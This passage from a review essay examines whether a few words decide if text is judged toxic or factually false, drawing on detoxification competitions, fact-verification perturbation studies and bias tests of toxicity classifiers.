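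Zhang and colleagues don't report hiding an equal number of other words in the same responses, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from hiding these words in particular. The checker was trained on data in which 83 per cent of responses were safe, and it may be more likely to label a response "safe" whenever it is given less text. The tagger's words overlapped with the human spans by 62.3 per cent in the responses whose label changed, compared with 16.3 per cent in those that stayed unsafe. Hiding the wrong words therefore seems to have worked less well, though this evidence is indirect. The tagger may also do worst on responses that are hard to make safe by hiding anything, which would produce the same pattern.

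The average of 1.1 spans also gives little indication of how many words the researchers hid, because spans that depend on context can be long. In one example, a user asks whether China's measures against COVID-19 are excessive and the chatbot answers "Why not?" The annotators marked the entire reply. Hiding it leaves the checker with only the prompt, so a changed label in that case isn't evidence that a few tokens decide the judgment. Zhang and colleagues report neither separate results for these cases nor the average span length.

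The 1,988 responses also seem to leave out the checker's mistakes. No annotator called the response unsafe in about 22 per cent of the cases that the checker flags, so these responses have no human span to hide. If the test had included them in that proportion, more than 400 responses would have stayed unsafe when the researchers hid the human spans, but only 67 did. The test must therefore have covered almost only responses on which the checker and the annotators agreed.

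The checker was also trained on labels from the same group of annotators who marked the spans, so we would expect its labels to depend on at least some of the same words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the marked spans are close to necessary for the label given by a classifier trained on these people's judgements. It doesn't show how people would label the masked responses, because nobody was asked to label them.

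### Rewriting the responses

People did judge altered text in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave 14,632 prompts to four chatbots, and the checker flagged between 440 and 503 responses from each. A third network, the rewriter, had been trained on safe alternatives written by the annotators, and it replaced the flagged responses. The checker still flagged 156 to 176 responses per chatbot after rewriting, a reduction of 60 to 68 per cent. After the researchers trained the rewriter further, rewarding it when the checker classified its output as safe, the number fell to between 72 and 89.

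Five annotators also judged a sample of 100 responses. They labelled 92.6 per cent of the originals as unsafe, 36.5 per cent of the first rewrites, and 9.7 per cent of the rewrites produced after the rewriter had further training. Fluency and coherence hardly changed. On a scale of 1 to 5, informativeness fell from 2.85 to 2.75 with the first rewriter, which sometimes just deleted the unsafe content.

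The meaning of the 36.5 per cent is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe the 100 responses as ones that the rewriter had successfully made safe, which presumably means that the checker had passed them. If so, people disagreed with the checker about more than a third of the first rewrites. But the researchers conclude that the checker is trustworthy, because the human labels fell about as much as the checker's did over all flagged responses. That comparison makes sense only if the 100 came from all flagged responses, including those that the rewriter failed to fix.

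The rewriter could change any number of words, so its success isn't evidence that a few words decide the label. Its failure to fix "He is such a stupid person" is more informative. It deleted the one rude word, but Zhang and colleagues still find the result, "He is such a person", irritating. When the researchers trained a rewriter that couldn't see the prompt, between 38 and 95 more responses per chatbot stayed unsafe, so whether a reply is unsafe depends at least partly on the conversation around it.

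### What COLD found about keywords

The other study that Jin and colleagues cite, COLD, supports their claim less well. Deng and colleagues found that Chinese language models were more likely to write something offensive after a prompt that mentioned certain groups or contained words for negative attitudes. These words make offensive output more likely, but they need not be what makes a text offensive, and a prompt containing them can be harmless.

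The dataset also offers a rough check on whether words predict the label. Deng and colleagues collected many of their 37,480 posts by searching for keywords about race, gender and region, ranging from neutral descriptions such as "black man" to slurs. Of the 33,626 posts that contain at least one keyword, 49 per cent are offensive, compared with 39 per cent of the 3,854 that contain none. Posts with a keyword are therefore only slightly more likely to be offensive. But many of the keywords only name a group (classifiers tend to overreact to such names), so this is a poor test of whether profanity predicts the label.

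The list of 14,000 sensitive words is a better test. Deng and colleagues' own classifier labelled 81 per cent of the test posts correctly. The runner-up, Baidu's commercial filter, was 18 points behind, so the word list was right on at most about 63 per cent. Labelling every post "not offensive" would have been right on 60 per cent. The list may have been a bad one, since censors and moderators compile such lists for many purposes. But Deng and colleagues also count veiled attacks as offensive, and no word list would catch most of those.

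The two studies differ in what they label. When Zhang and colleagues ran a COLD-trained classifier on their own test responses, its F1 for finding unsafe ones was 32.3, compared with 25.8 for random labels and 74.6 for their own checker. They suspect that much of the gap comes from SAFECONV's conversational setting.

### Marking words, then replacing them

Much of the research on detoxification has assumed that particular words make a text toxic. *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (Gusev, 2022) traces this approach to a 2018 paper on changing a text's style. The 2018 method used counts to find phrases typical of the unwanted style, removed them, and filled the gaps with material from similar sentences in the desired style. Later systems found the words by using a classifier's attention or by comparing a language model trained on toxic text with one trained on neutral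 text. A word much more probable under the toxic model than under the neutral one probably carries the toxic style.

Gusev's system instead learned the edits from 11,090 pairs of toxic Russian texts and their polite versions. A first network labels each word "keep", "delete" or "replace", or marks that text should be inserted beside it. A second network writes the new words. In 238 of 875 test texts, or 27 per cent, the first network marked no replacements or insertions, so the system had at most to delete words. In the other 73 per cent, it marked at least one replacement or insertion.

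In the organisers' human evaluation, the system made 82.4 per cent of texts non-toxic, the best result of any entry. Rewrites by people reached 88.8 per cent. The system scored 79.1 per cent on keeping the meaning, below the 82.2 per cent of a baseline that rewrote the whole text. Gusev's examples suggest why both kinds of failure occur. "What bastards these people are!!!" became "How bad these people are!", which raters still considered toxic. The system had replaced the swear word, but the remark still attacks the same people. Another text complained that the carpenters in Russia are terrible, with an obscenity for emphasis. The system deleted the criticism along with the obscenity, leaving only "the carpenters in Russia", and raters found that the meaning had been lost.

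### Deleting the words on a list

The most direct test of the precedent is to delete every word on a list of rude words and ask people about the result. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, included this deletion as a baseline in a nine-language competition. The competition's data follow the procedure of ParaDetox, an earlier English dataset. One person rewrites a toxic sentence politely, or skips it if that is impossible. Others check that the two versions mean the same, and a third group checks that the new one is inoffensive. For each language the organisers assembled 1,000 pairs, mostly of 5 to 20 tokens, and used 600 for the final test.

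People judged 100 test sentences per language in three ways. For toxicity, they saw the original and the new version in random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither. The new version scored 1 if the original was more toxic, 0.5 if neither was, and 0 if the new version was. For meaning, they answered yes or no to whether the two had a similar sense. For fluency, the new version scored 1 if it was at least as fluent as the original. The final score multiplies the three:

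joint score = toxicity × meaning × fluency.

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, added six languages and replaced the human raters with automatic scoring. They scored toxicity and meaning with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model fine-tuned on the earlier human ratings. No language model they tried matched human judgments of fluency, so they scored it with a program made for evaluating translations, which works partly by comparing the text with a human rewrite. The table gives averages over the languages in each year, and higher is better in every column.

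| Version of the text | Toxicity, 2024 | Meaning, 2024 | Fluency, 2024 | Toxicity, 2025 | Meaning, 2025 | Fluency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Listed words deleted | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Best competing system | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Human rewrite | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

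Nobody rated unchanged texts in 2024, so the first three figures in the top row are the scores two identical sentences would get under the scoring rules. The best system in 2024 was Llama 3 70B prompted with ten examples, except in Amharic, for which the team used another model. The best in 2025 was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B.

Deletion clearly helps, but less than half as much as a human rewrite. For a toxicity score of *s*, the share of texts that became less toxic exceeds the share that became more toxic by 2*s* − 1. In 2024 this difference was about 41 percentage points for deletion and 90 for human rewrites. If removing a couple of profane words usually made a sentence acceptable, deletion should have come much closer to the human figure, at least where the list contained the right words.

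Deletion's scores varied widely between languages. In English, human raters gave it 0.85 for toxicity (higher is better), its best toxicity score in any language, but only 0.63 for meaning and 0.88 for fluency. In German it scored 0.59 for toxicity and 0.99 for meaning, probably because it left most sentences unchanged. The English list had 3,390 entries and the German one 247, but list size doesn't fully explain the differences, since a list of 430 Arabic words did better on toxicity than one of 141,000 Russian words.

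Deletion averaged 0.56 on the joint score in 2024. It beat four of the 15 teams that entered all nine languages, as well as mT5, a multilingual model that the organisers fine-tuned for the task. Some systems that rewrite whole sentences are evidently worse than simply deleting the words on a list. But an unchanged sentence would have scored 0.5 by the same formula, more than deletion scored in English, Chinese or Russian. In those languages, the damage to meaning and fluency outweighed the gain in politeness.

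Deletion looks better relative to doing nothing in the organisers' automatic scores for 2024. Deletion scored 0.30, unchanged text 0.13 and human rewrites 0.61. These scores are less trustworthy than the human ratings. The classifier behind them gave human rewrites in Chinese 0.27 for non-toxicity, while people gave the same rewrites 0.96.

### Why deletion falls short

Deletion can fail because the list lacks the offending word, or because the sentence is still toxic without it. Only the second failure counts against the claim about critical tokens, and the averages don't separate the two. The Ukrainian results come closest to doing so. Dementieva and colleagues found their Ukrainian sentences by searching tweets for words from a dictionary of obscenities, and the deletion list included the same dictionary, so nearly every sentence should have contained a listed word. Deletion still scored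 only 0.71 for toxicity, no better than the average, while human rewrites scored 0.99. This suggests that many sentences stay about as toxic after their obscenities are deleted.

The Japanese results are a reason for caution about the Ukrainian figure. For Japanese, too, the organisers used a word list to find sentences and reused it for deletion. Yet in the 2025 results deletion scored 0.501 for toxicity and 1.000 for meaning, almost exactly the same as unchanged text, so the program seems to have deleted almost nothing. This is more likely due to a fault in matching the words, perhaps because Japanese puts no spaces between them, than to a shortage of listed words. If the matching also failed on some Ukrainian sentences, for instance because of unusual spellings, the Ukrainian figure understates what deletion can do.

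The organisers' examples show that deletion can damage a sentence even when it removes the right word. It works well when the swear word adds only emphasis. "Getting my ass kicked by" some practice tests becomes "getting kicked by" them, and the human rewrite is the same. But when the swear word is the verb, deleting it can leave nonsense. One sentence uses an obscene verb to say that the speaker likes to ruin people's fun, and deletion turns it into "I like to up people's fun". Deletion can also lose the speaker's opinion. The German for "What a shitty year" becomes "What a year", which could be praise, whereas the human rewriter replaced the swear word with "bad".

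In such sentences a single word is critical and replacing it works, as Jin and colleagues' example implies. Deleting it fails only because the word also carries part of the message. So the low scores for meaning in English don't count against the claim that one word decides the label. Jin and colleagues mention "removing or changing" a profane word together, but the scores show that the two can have quite different results.

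Telling a rewriting system which words are on the list had mixed results. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) tagged listed words for mT0, a multilingual model that had done well the year before. Their automatic joint score on the nine original languages was 0.612, compared with 0.675 for the same model without their additions. They had also trained the model further and sent some texts through it twice, so the tags may not have caused the lower score. Another team in the 2025 competition combined mT0 with word replacement for Tatar, one of the languages for which the organisers supplied no training pairs. That team scored 0.617, the best of any entry in Tatar, compared with 0.580 for mT0 alone. Word lists may be most useful where a model has had little training on which words are rude.

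By 2025 the best systems no longer depended on such lists. According to the language model that judged them, several produced better rewrites than people did in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. The Hebrew result is doubtful, because the judge rated only 58 per cent of the human rewrites as keeping the meaning, although two annotators, or an annotator and a corrector, had checked each one for this. Dementieva and colleagues told the 2025 annotators to delete words only as a last resort, so the human rewrites can't show how often deletion alone would have been enough.

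### The sentences nobody rewrote

All these scores come from sentences that someone had already chosen as suitable for rewriting, which favours sentences with a few bad words. For the 2024 competition, Dementieva and colleagues define toxicity as vulgar or profane language in a text whose overall message may be neutral or toxic, but which is not hateful and does not directly insult a person or group. This definition requires a rude word and excludes much of the abuse that would still be abusive without that word, although some insults got through, such as "you have proven to be an arse hole".

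For the Chinese data, the organisers kept only comments with one to five toxic words, and only if those words made up less than half of the comment. This filter makes sense for a rewriting exercise, but it means the data can't be evidence that toxic comments contain few toxic words. Annotators rewrote 1,031 of the 1,380 comments that passed this filter and a classifier's check. They judged the other 349 either not toxic or impossible to rewrite.

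For Hindi, the organisers started with 2,328 posts that an earlier project had labelled profane or offensive, leaving out its third category, hate speech. A researcher judged only 1,007 (43 per cent) to be detoxifiable. Deletion made about 35 per cent of those less toxic on balance. If deletion and human rewriting had both failed on every rejected post, their success rates over the whole collection would be about 15 and 41 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, and the Hindi list of words to delete had only 133 entries, but the calculation shows how much selecting posts can raise the apparent success of changing a few words.

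The six languages added in 2025 show the same pattern. For Japanese, a single annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous discussion site, rewrote 600 and rejected the other 83 per cent. Some of the rejected sentences weren't toxic, but most were toxic throughout, which left nothing to rewrite. The site is notoriously rough, and a different annotator might have rewritten more. For Hebrew, Dementieva and colleagues kept only comments that a language model had classified as explicitly offensive, and discarded implicitly offensive and borderline ones. For Italian, they discarded tweets that were too mild or too severe.

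The French data show most directly how the selection relates to the severity of the abuse. Perspective API had scored French sentences from Reddit for toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100. The organisers used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each sentence with a score of at least 50 could be made neutral without drastically changing its content. It rejected 22 per cent of those that scored between 50 and 75, and about half of those that scored 75 or more. The more toxic a sentence is, the less likely it is to have a polite version that means the same. These figures depend on one model's judgements, and nobody reports having checked its rejections by hand. But they agree with what the Japanese annotator found, and we would expect sentences whose whole point is abuse to be hard to make neutral.

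A rejected sentence may still have critical tokens in the sense defined earlier. An annotator would probably reject "I hate women" because no polite version has the same meaning, but changing one word makes it harmless. The rejection rates measure how often the message itself is toxic, not how many words would have to change to flip the label if the meaning could change too. Jin and colleagues require only that the sentence become a normal one, so they would count "I hate oranges" as a success, though it would fail for anyone who wants to detoxify a text and keep its author's meaning.

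## Swapping names, numbers and relations in factual text

Hiding the marked words changed a classifier's label for nearly all unsafe SAFECONV responses. The equivalent experiment for truth is to change a name, a number or a relation in a true statement and see whether the statement is still true or a source still supports it. Researchers have made hundreds of thousands of such changes, mostly to train or test automatic fact-checkers.

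### Swaps made by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a neural network that checks whether a news article supports a sentence in its summary. They had no large set of labelled errors to train it on, so they made one by using rules to alter sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Change | Example |
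|---|---|
| Another name from the article | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux" |
| Another number from the article | a debt of 12.6 million dollars becomes 3.45 million |
| Another pronoun | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" |
| Adding or removing "not" | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted" |

Each rule changed one item, replacing a name only with another name and a number only with another number. Without a similar restriction, the claim about critical tokens would be trivial. As examples of supported sentences, the researchers used the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back.

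The labels came from rules rather than readers, and a sentence counted as unsupported if a program had swapped something in it. The training data are therefore based on the assumption that changing one name or number can make a sentence unsupported, so they can't be evidence for it. The assumption is usually safe for names and numbers but weaker for pronouns, since most readers would take "your estranged wife" for a slip.

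After training on about a million of these examples, FactCC scored 74 per cent on 503 sentences written by real summarising systems, where guessing would score 50. Similar networks trained on human-written claims from other tasks scored only 52. Some real errors look like swaps. An article about the guitarist B.B. King quoted a publicist, Angela Moore, as saying that he was home and resting, but a summary said that Moore herself was "back home resting". But most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which people spot easily but Kryściński and colleagues found hard to turn into a rule. FactCC also couldn't catch errors that depend on how two sentences of a summary fit together.

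### Changing the evidence

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence. Its dataset, VitaminC, draws on edits that people made to Wikipedia. One edit raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. With that edit, a claim that Toyota had sold more than 5 million Priuses would go from refuted to supported. The tokens that decide whether a statement is supported may therefore be in the evidence rather than in the statement.

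Annotators wrote claims for the edits, producing 325,724 claim-evidence pairs, and the researchers added 163,180 pairs based on edits that annotators had invented. They tested a small language model trained on FEVER, an older collection of claims about Wikipedia. When they replaced the evidence with a nearly identical version that called for a different verdict, the model changed its verdict only 56 per cent of the time, so it was evidently missing many of the words that mattered. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86 per cent.

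VitaminC also nearly provides the control that the SAFECONV experiment lacked. Annotators checked 304,671 edited sentences that a classifier had flagged as likely to contain a changed fact, and found that only 35 per cent did. The other edits left the facts unchanged, for example by replacing "stringent" with "drastic" or listing the same two figures in a different order. The size of an edit was a poor guide to whether it changed a fact. A rule based on size alone had an F1 of 64, compared with 81 for a network given only the changed words and 83 for one given the whole sentence.

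So which words changed mattered much more than how many, and the changed words were nearly enough on their own. This is some of the best evidence that a few words disproportionately influence what a factual sentence asserts. It isn't a randomised experiment, because Wikipedia's editors mostly update outdated figures, so numbers are overrepresented among the changed words.

### Changing only the number

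Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, took real claims from fact-checking websites, each with its evidence, and rewrote the numbers in six ways. Some rewrites kept the value, such as "twelve" for "12". Others changed it, raising numbers written out in words by 10 per cent and raising or lowering numbers preceded by "about" by 40 or 50 per cent. The researchers also replaced numbers with random ones of the same length, put a minus sign in front of percentages, or replaced each digit with a # sign.

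In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro labelled a claim false when the original claim was true.

| What happened to the number | Claims labelled false |
|---|---|
| No change | 22% |
| Same value, written in words | 19% |
| Roughly the same value, with "about" | 23% |
| A range that includes the value | 18% |
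| Different value, written in words | 86% |
| Different value, with "about" | 93% |
| A range that excludes the value | 93% |
| Random number of the same length | 90% |
| Minus sign added | 39% |
| Digits hidden | 17% |

Rewriting a number without changing its value made little difference, while a wrong value raised the share labelled false to around 90 per cent. The model was therefore reacting to the value, not to the edit itself. GPT-5 had shown much the same pattern in the 2025 study. For claims like these, a single number can decide the label. These results don't show whether numbers have more influence than other words, because Aarnes and Setty changed only numbers, in claims chosen for containing them.

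Some of the model's apparent mistakes are also debatable. In one example from *NumPert*, a claim gave 330,000 dollars and the evidence gave 300,000, and a model dismissed the difference as minor. Many readers would do the same in conversation, but the difference would matter in a tax return. Models had more trouble with the minus signs because they often took them for typing errors.

### Planted errors and real ones

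These experiments show that changing one word can make a true statement false, but not how often the false statements that models write are one word away from being true. Goyal and Durrett approached that question by training detectors on swaps like those of Kryściński and colleagues. The detectors scored over 90 per cent on swaps that weren't in their training data. They scored between 72 and 77 per cent on real errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and between 51 and 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, on real errors in the one-sentence XSum summaries.

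The researchers attribute this to a difference in the errors. Swapping names and numbers poorly imitates the invented details in XSum summaries and the garbled events in the other summaries. Pronoun swaps produced almost all of the few garbled events among the artificial errors.

But detectors trained on real errors from one source also do poorly on another. Goyal and Durrett's best detector trained on real XSum errors scored only 56 per cent on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while the best detector trained on swaps scored 77 per cent. Some of the poor transfer must therefore come from differences between kinds of text rather than from the swaps being artificial.

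Later tests give mixed results. The largest gap between detecting planted and real errors is in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test of long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro located planted errors with an F1 of 0.64 and real ones with 0.10, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.45 to 0.07. The most common real errors concerned the relative positions of objects, and most models found fewer than 15 per cent of those. Such an error may still be a single wrong word, such as "left" for "right", so poor detection doesn't prove that an error is spread over many words.

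Aarnes and Setty (2026) found a similar problem with numbers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on claims with altered numbers until it caught 98 per cent of the changes that made a true claim false. They then tested it on number changes from VitaminC, where each claim comes with two versions of the evidence. It classified the claim correctly against both versions for 54 per cent of the pairs, compared with 84 per cent before the training. It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it accepted 24.9 million dollars as support for a film having grossed "more than $25 million". Training on both kinds of change gave about 98 per cent accuracy on each.

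The main counterexample comes from peer reviews of scientific papers. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 real errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 reviews, but its false alarm rate was 22 per cent. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, so its success is only weak evidence that planted errors closely resemble real ones.

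Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the test, and that scores from planted and natural errors shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing. A high score on swapped names is therefore evidence that a detector catches such swaps, but it doesn't show what share of real errors consist of one wrong name or number. People have to read what models write to find that share. In the summaries discussed earlier, those errors were a large group but far from all of the errors.

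### Taking the error out

Deleting an insult can make a sentence acceptable, but deleting a wrong date leaves the claim incomplete. Hiding the unsafe words in SAFECONV usually changed the label, but when Aarnes and Setty replaced the numbers in true claims with # signs, GPT-5.4 Pro was no more likely than before to call the claims false (last row of the table on numbers). This may be because, as the models' reasoning in *NumPert* shows, they often treated the # signs as placeholders and filled in the numbers from the evidence.

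Aarnes and Setty count a claim with a hidden number as false, which seems too strict, because "Everest is #,### metres high" is neither true nor false until somebody fills in the digits. Schuster and colleagues handle this better by defining the key words in a piece of evidence as the smallest set whose removal changes the verdict to "not enough information". By that standard, hiding the critical words makes a toxic text harmless but leaves a false text incomplete.

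Filling the gap is also harder. Almost any mild word can replace an insult, but usually only one date is right, and it isn't given in the rest of the text. *CLIFF* (2021), a study of summaries, hid the place name in a sentence about an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" and had a language model fill the blank. The model wrote "a field in South Yorkshire". The researchers wanted false sentences for training, and this was an easy way to get them.

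Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether 14 language models could find and correct planted errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions. The errors were altered numbers, invented details, and facts moved from one person or place to another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified whether a text contained an error about 84 per cent of the time. Most of the others scored between 50 and 70 per cent (guessing would score 50). Nearly all the models did substantially worse at locating the error and correcting it.

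Correction is easier when someone supplies the missing fact. Schuster and colleagues trained a language model to revise an outdated Wikipedia sentence to agree with a newer claim, while changing as little as possible. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time, according to their own fact-checking model. So a small edit is often enough to repair a false sentence, provided the editor has the correct fact.

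Making a false claim true is harder than making a true claim false, which also affects which experiments exist. *NumPert* includes changes that make true claims false but none that do the reverse, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting its number may not be enough. Most of the evidence that a few words decide whether a text is true therefore comes from making true claims false.

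Deletion does work for unsupported additions. Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael goes to the bookstore on Thursday", which a faulty translation changes by adding "happily" and "with his friend". Removing those four words repairs the translation, much as removing a swear word used for emphasis repairs a rude sentence. An invented detail in the middle of a sentence can often be removed this way, but removing a wrong answer to a question leaves no answer.

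### Why no list of false words can exist

A word list can pick out insults but not falsehoods, because the same word can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Li and colleagues give an example of a two-sentence summary in which "Ebola" is right in the first sentence, which is about the first Ebola vaccine, but wrong in the second, where the article was about a COVID-19 vaccine.

Word types can still show where errors are likely. Qiu and colleagues checked text written by language models and found especially high error rates in numbers and dates, which can help a fact-checker decide what to look up first. But these rates don't show whether a particular number or date is wrong. The list of names, dates and numbers that Jin and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it would include "1934" or "1943" regardless of which was correct.

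Even adding "not", which reverses whether a sentence is true, may not change whether a source supports it. An article that never mentions China supports neither "China has already started clinical trials" nor its negation.

### A biography with one wrong year

Long answers add a further complication, because each claim in them depends on its own words. Take this short biography:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. In 1895 she married Pierre Curie. Together they discovered polonium and radium in 1898. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in 1943.

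The biography can be split into ten atomic claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the move to Paris, her studies, the marriage, the two discoveries, the two prizes and her death. Only the last is wrong, since she died in 1934, so the atomic score is 0.9. Judged as a whole, the biography is false, but correcting one of its 54 words makes it true. By that measure, *S* is about 2 per cent of the text.

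Changing any of the seven years in the correct version of the biography would make it false, as would changing most of the names. Each change involves only one word, but every claim has at least one word that could be changed this way. A long factual text therefore has critical tokens throughout, unlike an otherwise civil comment with one insult.

The score also depends on how the checker splits the text. Counting each date separately from its event gives 17 claims and a score of 16/17, or 0.94. Counting each sentence as one claim gives 5/6, or 0.83. The same wrong year therefore lowers the score by 0.06 to 0.17, and Belikova and Rykov warn that scores based on different ways of splitting aren't interchangeable. With the original split into ten claims, deleting the last sentence would raise the score to 9/9, because this kind of score ignores what a text leaves out.

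Now suppose the year of death is correct but the second and third sentences read: "She moved to Paris in 1891 because of Pierre Curie, whom she married in 1895, and studied at the Sorbonne." The reason given for the move is false, as she didn't meet him until 1894. But all ten original claims are still true, and every name and date is right. A checker that looks only for those ten claims gives the text 10/10, while one that counts the reason for the move as an eleventh claim gives it 10/11.

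Replacing "because of" with "before meeting" makes the sentence true. A few words still decide whether it is judged factual, but none is a name, a date or a number. The example fits the general claim about critical tokens but counts against the narrower claim about which types of words are critical. A program that checked only the words on Jin and colleagues' list would miss the error.

Omissions are harder still to fit into the theory. The corrected biography could leave a reader thinking that Curie won the physics prize alone, although she shared it with her husband and Henri Becquerel. No word in the sentence is false, and correcting the impression means adding words, which a substitution test doesn't allow. Emphasis can also mislead, for instance if a biography spent a page on her private life and half a sentence on her research. Sometimes an omission also makes a remaining word false.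 One summary quoted by Kryściński and colleagues dates the video game *Space Invaders* to 1970, where the article had "the late 1970's".

### When the question picks out the word

The idea of critical tokens works best for a single short answer. If someone asks when Marie Curie died and the reply is "She died in 1943", the year determines whether the reply is judged factual. The question already assumes that she died, and rewording the rest of the reply would not change the judgment.

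Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, offer some support for this. They wanted to estimate how reliable a model's answer is by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, which requires a program that can tell when two answers state the same fact. They took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general-purpose program for comparing sentences gave the original and altered versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1, even though the few changed words made the altered answers wrong.

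Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison program on correct and incorrect answers that a language model had given to the same questions, so the program had to learn which differences mattered. Its input includes the question as well as the answer, and it gives more weight to tokens that bear on the answer. Weighting the token probabilities in a single answer this way improved estimates of whether that answer was reliable. This is better evidence than the 1,000 altered pairs, in which the researchers had chosen the key fact themselves.

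People don't entirely agree on the critical words even in short answers. Belikova and Rykov reanalysed the English answers from Mu-SHROOM, the competition with short factual questions, and compared each annotator's highlights with what most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.65. Some of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. In 22 per cent of the pairs of differing highlights, one highlight lay entirely inside the other.

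The question also helps identify the critical words, which Jin and colleagues identify by word type. In the false sentence "Madrid is the capital of France", the critical word is "Madrid" if the question asked for the capital of France, and "France" if it asked which country Madrid is the capital of. Both words are names, so their type doesn't show which one is critical, but the question does, even before a judge sees the answer. A request for a biography doesn't single out a word in this way.

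## How automatic judges respond to small changes of wording

Most of the experiments on toxic text relied on an automatic judge. For example, when Zhang and colleagues hid the unsafe words in SAFECONV, a trained classifier gave the new labels. Such a result could mean that the hidden words made the text unsafe, or that the classifier had learned to react to those words wherever they appear. To separate these explanations, researchers use sentences in which one word suggests a different label from the message as a whole. If a judge labels a harmless sentence unsafe because of one word, or labels a hateful sentence safe because it lacks such a word, the label's dependence on a few words comes from the judge rather than the text.

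### Harmless sentences with a suspect word

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced one such error to its cause. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, had trained a neural network on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The network gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

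The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. The share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was therefore roughly

0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same calculation gives 9 per cent for "atheist", about the average. A network that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity is right about most comments like these, but it misclassifies comments by people who use the word to describe themselves.

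To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote toxic and harmless templates, such as "I hate all ..." and "I am ...", and filled the gaps with dozens of words for groups of people. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since the rest of each template stays the same, differences in error rates between the words must come from the words themselves. They added up these differences as

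variation = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|,

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic, and FPR*ₜ* is that share for sentences containing the word *t*.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, and retrained the network. The variation fell from 74.1 to 52.9. When they instead added 4,620 randomly chosen passages, the variation rose slightly to 77.7, so the improvement didn't come from having more text. The network's performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The undue influence of "gay" therefore came at least partly from the mix of training examples, though more than two-thirds of the variation remained after the fix.

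*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Neither sentence is toxic, but swapping one of the four tokens changed the label, so *S* has one member by the definition used earlier and that token appears critical. A small *S* found with an automatic judge is evidence about toxicity only if people would also change their label.

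Changing a name can also change an automatic judge's score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) swapped people's names in four genres of English text and found that sentiment and toxicity models were biased towards the names of some famous people. Swapping a name shouldn't affect whether a statement is rude, though it can affect whether the statement is true.

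### Pairs of hateful and harmless sentences

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested many more kinds of sentence. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short English sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labelled each sentence and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93.

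The study tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT that the researchers had trained on different collections of tweets. The others were Perspective API, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each classifier labelled correctly in eight of the tests.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
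|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Hate with swearing | hateful | 83 | 73 | 100 | 1 |
| Slur used hatefully | hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Hateful statement negated | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Hateful statement quoted to condemn it | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Praise for a group | harmless | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
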